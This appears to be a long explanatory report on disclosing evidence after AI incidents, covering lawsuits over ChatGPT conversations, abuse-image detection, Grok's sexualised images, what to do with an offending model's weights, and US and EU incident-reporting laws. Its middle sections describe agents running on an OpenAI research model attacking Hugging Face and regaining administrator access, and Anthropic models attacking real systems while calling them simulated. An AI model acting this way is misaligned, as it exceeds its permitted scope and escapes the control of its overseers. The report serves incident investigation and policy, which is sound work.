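By then survivors, families and the British Columbia government were suing OpenAI in California, and the company wanted the court to keep the conversations sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she called a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the press had already made many of the communications public.

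OpenAI argued that publishing the ChatGPT conversations might affect the Canadian police investigation, but the police hadn't asked for secrecy. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they knew about OpenAI's request to seal the conversations and took no position on it. The company also cited privacy law in British Columbia, but the provincial government opposed the sealing, and nobody there had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. Finally, it cited the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, but didn't show that the Act applied to ChatGPT.

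Corley granted the plaintiffs' request to redact practical advice on making explosives and other weapons. She also allowed one person's name to be removed from the province's complaint. But she refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

Infobae describes the documents due on 8 December as the complaints with most of their redactions removed, which means the headlines about a release of the conversations need some qualification. The plaintiffs chose what to include, so a complaint can reveal a lot about a conversation and still leave out parts that would help OpenAI.

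### Raine v. OpenAI

The World Health Organization advises journalists who report on a suicide to leave out the method and tell readers where to find help, and the same advice suits incident reports. (In the United States and Canada, people in crisis can call or text 988.)

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son that April. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, so they could read them and quote them in their complaint without the company's permission. The public learned of their central allegations, that the chatbot had given him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

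Some of the strongest evidence in the complaint is numerical. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, which would mean the company had many warning signs.

In November 2025, OpenAI stated in *Our approach to mental health litigation* that the complaint included selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and that OpenAI had given the court the full transcripts under seal. It also argued in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides may be right about the numbers, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next.

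Because the transcripts are sealed, the family is spared from seeing the rest of their son's conversations in the newspapers, but the public sees only the excerpts that each side in the lawsuit chose. A neutral expert could read all the messages in which the boy mentioned suicide and count how often ChatGPT encouraged him to get help, how often it discouraged him, and how often it did both. The court could publish those counts without the transcripts.

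The boy couldn't consent to having his conversations published. His parents have a strong claim to speak for him, but a teenager may have told a chatbot things he specifically didn't want his parents to know. Relatives who decide to publish should quote only what their case needs and leave out what he wrote about his friends.

### Twenty million conversations in the New York Times case

The Raine family quoted one user's conversations. In the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the evidence comes from many users who have nothing to do with the dispute. The publishers wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later for a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024.

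OpenAI offered to search the sample for text from New York Times articles and hand over only the relevant conversations. The Times refused, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The offer was a good example of data minimisation, but OpenAI, the party accused of wrongdoing, would have run the search. Even a good-faith search can miss most of what matters, as OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR's investigators did.

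Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in her *Order* of 7 November 2025, told OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She found that OpenAI hadn't explained why two protections were inadequate: the court's protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence, and the company's "exhaustive de-identification" of the conversations, which means removing or masking names and other details that point to a person. She also noted that another judge had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of 5 million records in a separate case.

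OpenAI (2025) argued that these users had "no role or stake in this case" and no opportunity to object. This is a serious point because neither side in the lawsuit represents them. OpenAI defended their privacy, but it also had an interest in keeping the evidence from its opponents. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless upheld Wang's orders in January 2026. The National Law Review lists another protection that Wang had relied on, the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million.

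The conversations didn't become public. OpenAI said that only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access, and that the Times couldn't publish them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* adds that the company's access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes deleted and temporary chats, and that it is unclear how thorough the de-identification was.

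The main thing the public has learned is OpenAI's count of verbatim reproductions. In October 2026 the company told the court that its expert had found 24 in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes this as the company's argument, not a court finding. OpenAI also claims that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates, but its full brief is under seal.

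De-identification may have affected the evidence. The publishers allege that OpenAI made about 19 billion automated redactions and that these left the sample almost unusable. That would be an average of 950 redactions per conversation. If the software masked names in a copied news article, the copy might no longer match the original word for word. Whether this affected the count of 24 depends on which version the expert searched and how he allowed for the gaps. Anyone who publishes a count from redacted records should explain both.

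| | Tumbler Ridge | Raine | New York Times case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled disclosure | OpenAI at first, then a magazine and a judge | The parents, then the court | The court, which set terms for both sides |
| What the public learned | How OpenAI handled the account, and later some of the conversations | Excerpts, counts and each side's interpretation | OpenAI's count of verbatim copies |
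| What stayed private | Practical weapons advice and one name, under the December ruling | The full transcripts, which OpenAI filed under seal | The conversations and parts of the court papers |

### Images that most people may not hold

A judge can at least read a private conversation and decide what the public should see. Sexual images of children are even harder to share as evidence, because possessing them is generally a crime, and US federal law has no general exception for researchers or journalists. A company shouldn't attach such an image to an incident report, and an outsider who suspects one exists shouldn't download it to check.

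Investigators solve this problem by comparing image fingerprints. PhotoDNA, a tool that Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid, calculates a fingerprint from the pattern of light and dark in a picture. Unlike the fingerprint in a hash commitment, it stays similar if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. Child-protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints from images they have confirmed as illegal. A researcher can check a suspected image against such a list without looking at the image.

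Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, used this method in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) He examined LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5 billion web links to images, with captions, that developers had used to train image generators. The study worked roughly as follows:

1. Thiel used the dataset's own safety ratings to choose the entries most likely to be sexual.
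2. He checked the linked images against known abuse images with PhotoDNA.
3. He looked for other entries that resembled the matches, because new or unlisted images have no fingerprint on file.
4. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully examine such material, confirmed what they could. The researchers didn't view it.
5. The researchers reported the links to the Canadian centre and to its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

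The study found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The distinction between "suspected" and "confirmed" is essential when readers can't check the images. Both figures probably understate the problem, because many links no longer worked by 2023 and fingerprints can only match images that somebody has already found.

LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. These included the 1,008 confirmed in the Stanford study. LAION matched links and fingerprints, so its staff didn't have to look at the images either.

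A cleaned dataset can create a new hazard, because anyone who still has the old version could compare the two and find the removed links, which might serve as a directory of abuse images. LAION says it also removed a much larger number of mostly harmless links, so the difference doesn't reveal which were illegal. Companies should take the same precaution whenever they publish a corrected version of a file that others have already copied.

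### Estimating the scale of Grok's images

Fingerprints are much less useful against new AI-generated images, because nobody has catalogued them. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, xAI's chatbot, sexualize photographs of women and children. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so outsiders could count them, but there were far too many to inspect individually.

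The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in 11 days. From that sample, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

An estimate of 23,000 out of 4.6 million is 0.5%, or about 100 images in the sample. With so few images, chance alone could have moved the estimate noticeably, and the usual 95% margin of error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for mistakes in judging whether an image is sexual or whether the person in it is a child. Even so, the low end would be a very serious incident.

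The New York Times estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women among 4.4 million posts over a slightly shorter period. The two totals differ partly because the campaign group also counted men and children, and partly because "sexualised" has no fixed definition. Neither total measures how many people had their photographs altered without consent, which is a different kind of harm from creating an image of an invented adult. Counting those people would require the original pictures and the users' requests.

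Elon Musk said in January that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok. That doesn't contradict the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, because an image can sexualise a child who isn't naked. A company that responds to a published count should use the same definition, or explain why it prefers another.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation with legal authority to examine abuse images, reported in January that its analysts had found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 which users of a dark-web forum claimed to have made with Grok. The analysts judged the images criminal under UK law. Their findings were little help in estimating how common such images were. A report on abuse images should, if possible, draw on both a sample, to show the scale of the incident, and an authorised body, to confirm its nature.

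Public samples also miss anything that users made in private. Regulators can demand the company's own records. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, the European Commission opened one on 26 January, and California's attorney general began his own inquiry into xAI. An investigation lets regulators replace an estimate with a count from the company's logs, though opening one isn't a finding that the company broke the law.

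### Privacy as a shield for the company

Companies can easily abuse privacy as a reason for secrecy, because it sounds unselfish and outsiders can't see the data. One test is whether the people whose privacy is at stake support the claim. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI asked for more secrecy than the police or the provincial government had requested. The shooter couldn't speak for herself, and other people in her conversations may not have known they could object, so their silence doesn't prove that nobody minded. But that possibility would justify removing those people's details, whereas OpenAI wanted to seal everything.

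OpenAI also resisted a regulator whose job is to protect privacy. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for information about OpenAI's policies and ChatGPT's interactions with the shooter. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company didn't comply, received an order in September and then challenged it in court. OpenAI may have sound legal grounds, but a confidential disclosure to this regulator would have exposed the conversations to far fewer people than a public one, and much of the requested information concerned the company's own practices.

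OpenAI has a better case against the New York Times. Most of the 20 million conversations came from people with no part in the dispute, and the company proposed a narrower alternative instead of simply refusing. But critics, including Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, answer that a company worried about its users' privacy should have kept less of their data (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*).

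Canadian regulators gave this criticism some support in May 2026, when they found that OpenAI had collected vast amounts of personal information without valid consent while developing early versions of ChatGPT. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* adds that the company had released ChatGPT without rules for deleting data and has since promised a formal retention policy. But the publishers had asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its users' conversations, including deleted ones, in case they contained evidence. A company can't both delete a conversation promptly and preserve it for a lawsuit. It needs a policy that names the few records it will keep after an incident and sets a date for reviewing them.

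In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding evidence. They allege that for almost two years it failed to disclose two de-identified samples, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, while insisting that searching users' conversations would be difficult and would threaten their privacy. If this is true, OpenAI cited its users' privacy to avoid a search it had already done for its own purposes. *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, quotes OpenAI's spokesperson calling the allegations "blatantly false". *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August the company also denied in court that it had misrepresented its ability to search.

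Outsiders can't easily settle a dispute like this, but companies can make one less likely. When a company says that it can't search or share records without harming users, it should state what de-identified copies already exist and who has used them, which reveals nothing about any user. Privacy is a reason to withhold what a user said, but it rarely justifies withholding what the company did in response. The company can disclose how many employees reviewed an account, when they did so and which rule they applied without revealing anything about the user.

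### When disclosure harms victims again

The opposite complaint is that publication makes victims suffer again. Niki Sharma, a British Columbia legislator and former attorney general, called the published Tumbler Ridge conversations "deeply disturbing" and painful, though she also used them to argue for stronger AI regulation. In a small town, the children who survived may hear the worst passages from classmates even if they don't want to.

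Corley's refusal to redact the sexual content is the most difficult part of her ruling. The plaintiffs, who were suing over the shooting, had asked for the redaction. A jury will probably need to see how ChatGPT replied to someone who said she was a minor. The public needs to know that it allegedly answered requests for violent sexual fantasies, how often it did so and whether it ever refused, but might not need the wording. The argument for publishing the wording is that neither side would trust a summary written by the other. A court-appointed expert could have written the summary instead, although that would have taken time and money.

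Victims also disagree about what should be published. One family may want every word released so that the company can't escape blame, while another may never want to hear of the conversations again. Those who sue are more likely to favour disclosure, and reporters are more likely to speak to them. No single family should have a veto over the facts of an incident, but an editor can consider the most reluctant family's wishes when choosing between an excerpt and a paraphrase.

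Legal requests for evidence can be invasive even when everything handed over stays confidential. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raine family for a list of people who attended their teenage son's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. Lawyers often request evidence broadly, and some of it might bear on the causes of a death. But the mourners had even less to do with the Raines' lawsuit than ChatGPT users had to do with the New York Times lawsuit, in which OpenAI was defending those users' privacy. A company that asks a court to respect minimisation should apply it to its own requests.

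The case for withholding evidence is much clearer for sexual images. A report on the Grok incident doesn't need to include an example, and even a blurred one could identify the victim, because friends may recognise the background or the original photograph. A victim may still need a copy of an altered picture of herself, or a link to it, to get it removed or make a complaint. If the picture shows a child, it should be reported to the police or an authorised hotline, and nobody should make another copy.

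Warning victims and relatives before publication takes little effort but is easy to forget. Corley's ruling left lawyers five days to prepare the families they represented before the complaints were due in the public record. A company about to publish an incident report should give victims and relatives at least five days' notice, tell them which passages are distressing, and offer them a version without those. It should also tell them when the press is likely to call.

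## What should happen to the weights of a model involved in an incident?

Anyone who runs a model's weights has the system that caused the incident, even though a person would learn nothing from reading them. Private conversations and abuse images, by contrast, do harm when somebody looks at them.

Weights are both dangerous and unusually useful as evidence. A transcript records what a model did once. With the weights, an investigator can put the model back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it behaves differently. But someone who stole the weights could use the model to carry out attacks. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI restricted access to the model that did most of the damage, so the outside investigators couldn't rerun it. Anthropic reran its own models after they broke into real organisations during tests, and learned things it couldn't have learned from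 the transcripts alone.

### OpenAI's locked research model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. It was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and the company never planned to release it.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that by 23 July 2026 it had shut down all work involving the model and closely related models, and had locked their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a model to get answers) for the model and others derived from it. It moved the saved versions (checkpoints) to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to replace the encryption keys.

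On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The next day it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that it had missed. A developer can only secure the copies it knows about, so it should have a list of them before an incident occurs. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could still identify the model and control access to it, and that a model nobody could find or shut off would be a harder problem.

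OpenAI had good reasons to act quickly. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over part of its research infrastructure and reached login tokens for the service that stores its secrets. The same day, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Until OpenAI cleaned up, any running agent might have found something similar. Replacing the encryption keys also protected the weights from anyone who had obtained the old keys.

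Because OpenAI had locked the model, METR and Redwood's investigators, who arrived on 29 July, could read what it had done but not test why. This left some important questions open. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers couldn't query the model either, so the company doesn't seem to have locked it to keep outsiders away.

One question is how likely the attack was. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part, but this doesn't mean that a new agent would have had a 58% chance of joining. The agents read one another's messages, so a few early decisions may have swayed hundreds of others. To estimate this, the investigators could have restarted single agents many times from a point before they found the board, and counted how many went on to attack anything.

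They also couldn't test how much a mistaken belief affected the agents' behavior. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but thought the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built this check. If the agents had known, they might have submitted the answers and left Hugging Face alone. An investigator with access to the model could add a sentence to a transcript saying that the scorer had no such check, then see what the model did.

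The largest gap concerns how the model learned this behaviour. According to OpenAI, the research model trained during a period when agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet. It may have learned then to look for such access, or its training in persistence and teamwork might have produced the same behaviour anyway. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the board appeared could help separate these explanations, but the terms of the investigation excluded this question.

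Locking the weights also does nothing about text the model has already produced. A research model can influence a commercial one indirectly, for example by generating its training data. Wijk and colleagues weren't allowed to examine whether this model would eventually have influenced a commercial one. OpenAI should be able to answer that question from its own records without unlocking the weights.

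### What Anthropic learned by rerunning its models

Anthropic's main technique is called resampling. It works as follows:

1. Researchers cut a transcript just before an important action.
2. They leave the text as it was, or edit it, for instance by adding evidence that a website is real.
3. The model continues from that point many times. The results vary because a model chooses its words partly at random.
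4. If the test covers several steps, another Claude model invents the replies that websites and programs would have given.
5. A grading model judges whether the first model still took the harmful action.

Anthropic applied this to the models in the first three incidents it had disclosed.

| Model and starting point | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to uploading a malicious package | None | Acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays |
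| | Signs that the internet was real | Still about 45%, although it now said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11% |
| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | None | Never stopped |
| | A reminder of which targets were allowed, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| | The same reminder, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% |
| Research model, at the point where it had originally stopped | None | Stopped within 10 turns in 5.5% |
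| | An invented company name in place of the real one | Never stopped |
| Opus 4.7, attacking a real company | None | Continued in about 69%, sometimes only by reading pages or data |
| | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Continued in about 23% |
| | A firmer note from the operator | Never continued |

The results for Mythos 5 are the most troubling. If it had attacked because it believed, as it said, that everything was simulated, evidence to the contrary should have made it more cautious. That evidence changed what the model said but had no clear effect on its actions. It gave up its original route to uploading the package only when Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

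Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It had already identified the company as real, so adding a registration record for an established business made almost no difference, but telling it that it had no permission made a large difference. None of the original prompts specified which systems the models could attack, and the replays suggest that this omission mattered. Someone with only the transcript could have suspected this, but couldn't have measured the effect without rerunning the model.

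Resampling can also show how much of an outcome was luck. The research model's decision to stop was rare in the replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every 10 turns, it would have needed about 120 turns to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. But if whatever made it continue once also made it continue later, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

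An investigator can also test a safeguard that didn't exist at the time of the incident. The research model had looked for other targets after the machine it was supposed to attack shut down. Anthropic changed the model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty. In replays from the moment it discovered the shutdown, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time.

To find out whether the incidents could happen again, Anthropic gave the old transcripts to newer models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the malicious upload, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never held back when Anthropic replayed the moment at which the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, so a company that tested only the first transcript could easily have concluded that the problem was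 solved.

Anthropic also tested checkpoints, as an investigator might want to do with OpenAI's model. It ran checkpoints of Opus 5 from different stages of training through 12 invented scenarios, five times each, and graded how far the model twisted the evidence to suit its task, from 1 (not at all) to 10. The average score fell from about 4.4 early in training to about 1.9 midway and 1.7 near the end. This suggests that later training reduced the problem in Opus 5, but Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the behaviour in Mythos 5.

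When a replay in these experiments starts in the middle of an attack, the model may continue the attack partly because it has already behaved badly in the earlier text. The invented websites may also be unconvincing, and the grading model makes mistakes. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts more than any single percentage. It still trusts the chain of thought and the models' answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Resampling is best used to check an explanation that came from reading the transcript.

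### Access without possession

The investigator can do all of this without holding the weights, because the company can run the model on its own machines while the investigator sends it text and reads the replies. Ezell and colleagues argue that a severe incident could justify giving investigators access to the same model version in the same software environment. They suggest visits to the company's premises or a specially built connection with technical support. Investigators would also need settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and perhaps the code that connects the model to its tools.

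Anthropic's method weakens the safety argument for refusing such access. When another model invents the replies to the tested model's commands, no computer has to carry them out, so the tested model can't break into anything. Some risk remains because the answers may contain a working exploit and the company has to decrypt the weights to run the model. But a few investigators could read the answers on a secure system, as they already did with the transcripts, and the company could run the model on machines with no other connection.

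Restarting one agent would be much easier than recreating 1,200 agents that shared a message board, which is a reason to try single agents first. Reproducing the original conditions faithfully would also have taken time, because OpenAI had removed Artifactory, the software that hosted the board, from that research environment and had begun rebuilding the compromised cluster.

OpenAI was therefore right to lock the model at once, but its reasons for refusing any supervised test had weakened by the investigators' last visit in mid-August. It may still have been unsure that its systems were clean. However, it has said it will switch models back on only for particular tasks, in restricted environments and with monitoring, and a limited set of questions from the investigators could have met those conditions.

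Researchers without access to the weights can study other models instead. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the released models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tests carried it out in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating can make such attacks more likely, but it can't show that this happened at OpenAI.

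Some questions about an incident can only be answered with access to the model's internals, the numbers it calculates while it works. Anthropic has a tool that translates these numbers into English. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in connection with 234 actions, and for 44 of them the tool produced a description indicating that the surroundings were real. The model may have had doubts that it didn't write down, but the tool can invent things, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence.

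An investigator who can only send questions also can't be sure which model is answering. The company could run a later version that behaves better, perhaps by mistake. To prevent this, the company should publish a fingerprint of the weights when it locks them, and let an investigator on its premises check the file against the fingerprint before anyone runs the model.

### The options in order of exposure

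The table starts with the option that exposes the weights least.

| Option | What an investigator could establish | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Only what the transcripts and other records show | Nobody can ever rerun the model to test the company's explanation |
| Sealed preservation | Nothing more for now, but later tests remain possible | Theft, a lost encryption key, or a seal that nobody reviews |
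| Supervised queries | How often the behaviour recurs, what triggers it and whether a fix works | Dangerous answers, and a company that refuses awkward tests |
| Access to internals on company premises | Also whether the model's internal activity fits its stated reasoning | Exposure of trade secrets, and more opportunities to copy the weights |
| Transfer to a government institute | The same, without the company's permission for each test | A second target for thieves, and a government that might use the model itself |
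| Public release | Whatever any researcher in the world can think of testing | Anyone can repeat the harm, and nobody can undo the release |

The company should delete the weights only after outside investigators have finished with them and agreed in writing that they need no further tests. Deletion permanently removes the danger of theft if the company finds every copy, but it also destroys the best means of checking the company's account, and the company may benefit from that. If the weights are sealed, the company also has to keep the keys safe, since losing them amounts to deletion.

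Letting investigators query the model under supervision is usually the best compromise. They can use these queries to answer the questions about chance, mistaken beliefs and training that remained open at OpenAI. Investigators should ask for access to the model's internals when its stated reasoning is inconsistent with its actions, as with Mythos 5.

Transferring the weights to a government makes sense mainly if the company can't be trusted to preserve them or is about to close. Otherwise a government institute can learn a great deal by testing the model without holding its weights. Ezell and colleagues cite the British and American AI safety institutes' pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model. Similar testing could follow an incident without creating another copy to guard. A model that is good at hacking is also valuable to intelligence agencies, so the law would have to limit what a government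 could do with a transferred copy.

The case for a strict lock may weaken with time. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many people think public models are three to six months behind the best private ones. Once anyone can download a model that is equally good at hacking, a thief gains less by stealing the locked one. The company should therefore review the lock every few months and consider allowing queries it previously refused. This doesn't justify publishing the weights, because the locked model may still be unusually willing to attack.

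### When the weights are already public

If a developer published the weights before an incident, investigators don't need anyone's permission to rerun the model. The developer can withdraw its official copy, but it can't delete copies that other people have downloaded.

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew them shortly afterwards, explaining that they had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and put copies back online. This was a missed test and not an incident, but withdrawing weights after an incident would also fail to remove copies that people had already downloaded.

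Withdrawing the weights still keeps people from downloading the model by accident and signals that something is wrong. It does little to stop anyone who wants the dangerous version. Perrigo notes that users can sometimes strip the guardrails from a public model, and a person who has done so won't replace it with a safer one.

Withdrawal can also make honest research harder. If the official copy disappears, an investigator has to use one from a stranger, who may have altered it. The developer should publish a fingerprint of the original weights so that researchers can check their copies. Websites that host models could use the same fingerprint to find exact duplicates, but not altered copies.

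The developer should also explain what went wrong, which versions have the fault, and whether models others have built from them may share it. Most people who hold a copy don't want to hurt anyone, and many will replace it if they know they should. If the developer removes the model's page without explanation, these people may keep using the faulty model for years.

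## What do AI incident laws require to be disclosed, and what do they let companies withhold?

Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from companies that chose to publish it, or from journalists and lawsuits. Laws on AI incidents have added very little so far. By December 2026, California and the European Union had reporting rules in force for the most advanced models, and laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under all of these rules, incident reports go to a government office, not to the public. California's government said the attack on Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold.

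### Which incidents count in California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations or has started to. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

1. Somebody copies, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
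2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

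These thresholds exclude most of the incidents described so far. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, far fewer than 50. In the worked example of the chatbot that gave advice about toxic substances, four accounts received usable instructions, but the company knew of no injury. A company doesn't have to report even the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody gets hurt. A near miss can count only under the fourth category, which requires no injury but has several other conditions.

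### What California receives and releases

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to cover how many people the incident harmed, what caused it, or what the developer did about it. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

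SB 53 exempts the report from the California Public Records Act, so nobody can obtain it through a public-records request. The Legislature reasoned that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Only some reports do, but the exemption covers every part of every report, including the date. The state doesn't have to show that releasing a particular passage would do harm, which a federal agency generally must do under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption doesn't stop the developer from publishing its own copy.

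Under SB 53, state officials may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell the victims or other companies with the same weakness, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

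From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. It has to leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

### What companies may redact

SB 53 has a fairly strict rule on redaction, but it covers the documents that developers must publish about their models, not incident reports.

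| Document under SB 53 | Who receives it | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, unless the developer publishes them |
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Everyone | The text, with redactions |
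| Transparency report on each newly released model | Everyone | The text, with redactions |
| The state's yearly report on incidents | Legislature and Governor | At most, anonymised totals and trends |

In the framework and the transparency reports, a developer may make only those redactions that are necessary for one of these reasons:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
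- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law

Embarrassment and privacy are not on the list, though a privacy law could justify a redaction under the last reason. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of any redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

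This would be a good rule for public incident reports because it requires developers to give a reason for every redaction and to keep the full text, so a court can check the reason later. But the duty to keep records doesn't extend to the evidence of an incident. SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to keep the transcripts after filing its short statement.

The law bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban isn't limited to compulsory documents, so it could apply to a voluntary blog post about an incident. However, it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and an account that merely omits an awkward date would be hard to challenge.

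Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so they have the same high threshold. They also copied California's redaction rule almost word for word. But both will require a report within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

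The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The report goes to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may share incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use with other government bodies.

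The California and Illinois provisions on sharing mention incident reports but not the summaries of internal-use assessments. Arnold and Llerena call such limits confusing in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), an Institute for Law and AI analysis. They argue that these assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, which is mainly a federal matter.

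All three states can let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one exists, instead of their own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California might not receive any.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, goes furthest in checking what companies redact. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copies or notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

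The Act's yearly audit gives an outsider a legal right to compare a redacted document with the original, which the California and New York laws don't. But the audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor could still examine how a developer handled an incident, because the developer's framework has to cover incident handling and the developer has to follow it. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to compare an incident report with the transcripts. The developer can also redact the auditor's report, even in the version it gives the state.

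The Illinois Act sets its threshold for property damage at $1 billion. Capitol News Illinois reported it as $1 million in its coverage of the 6 July 2026 signing, which made the law sound broader than it is.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act counts many more events as serious incidents, including the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single suicide or poisoning could qualify if an AI system led to it, even indirectly.

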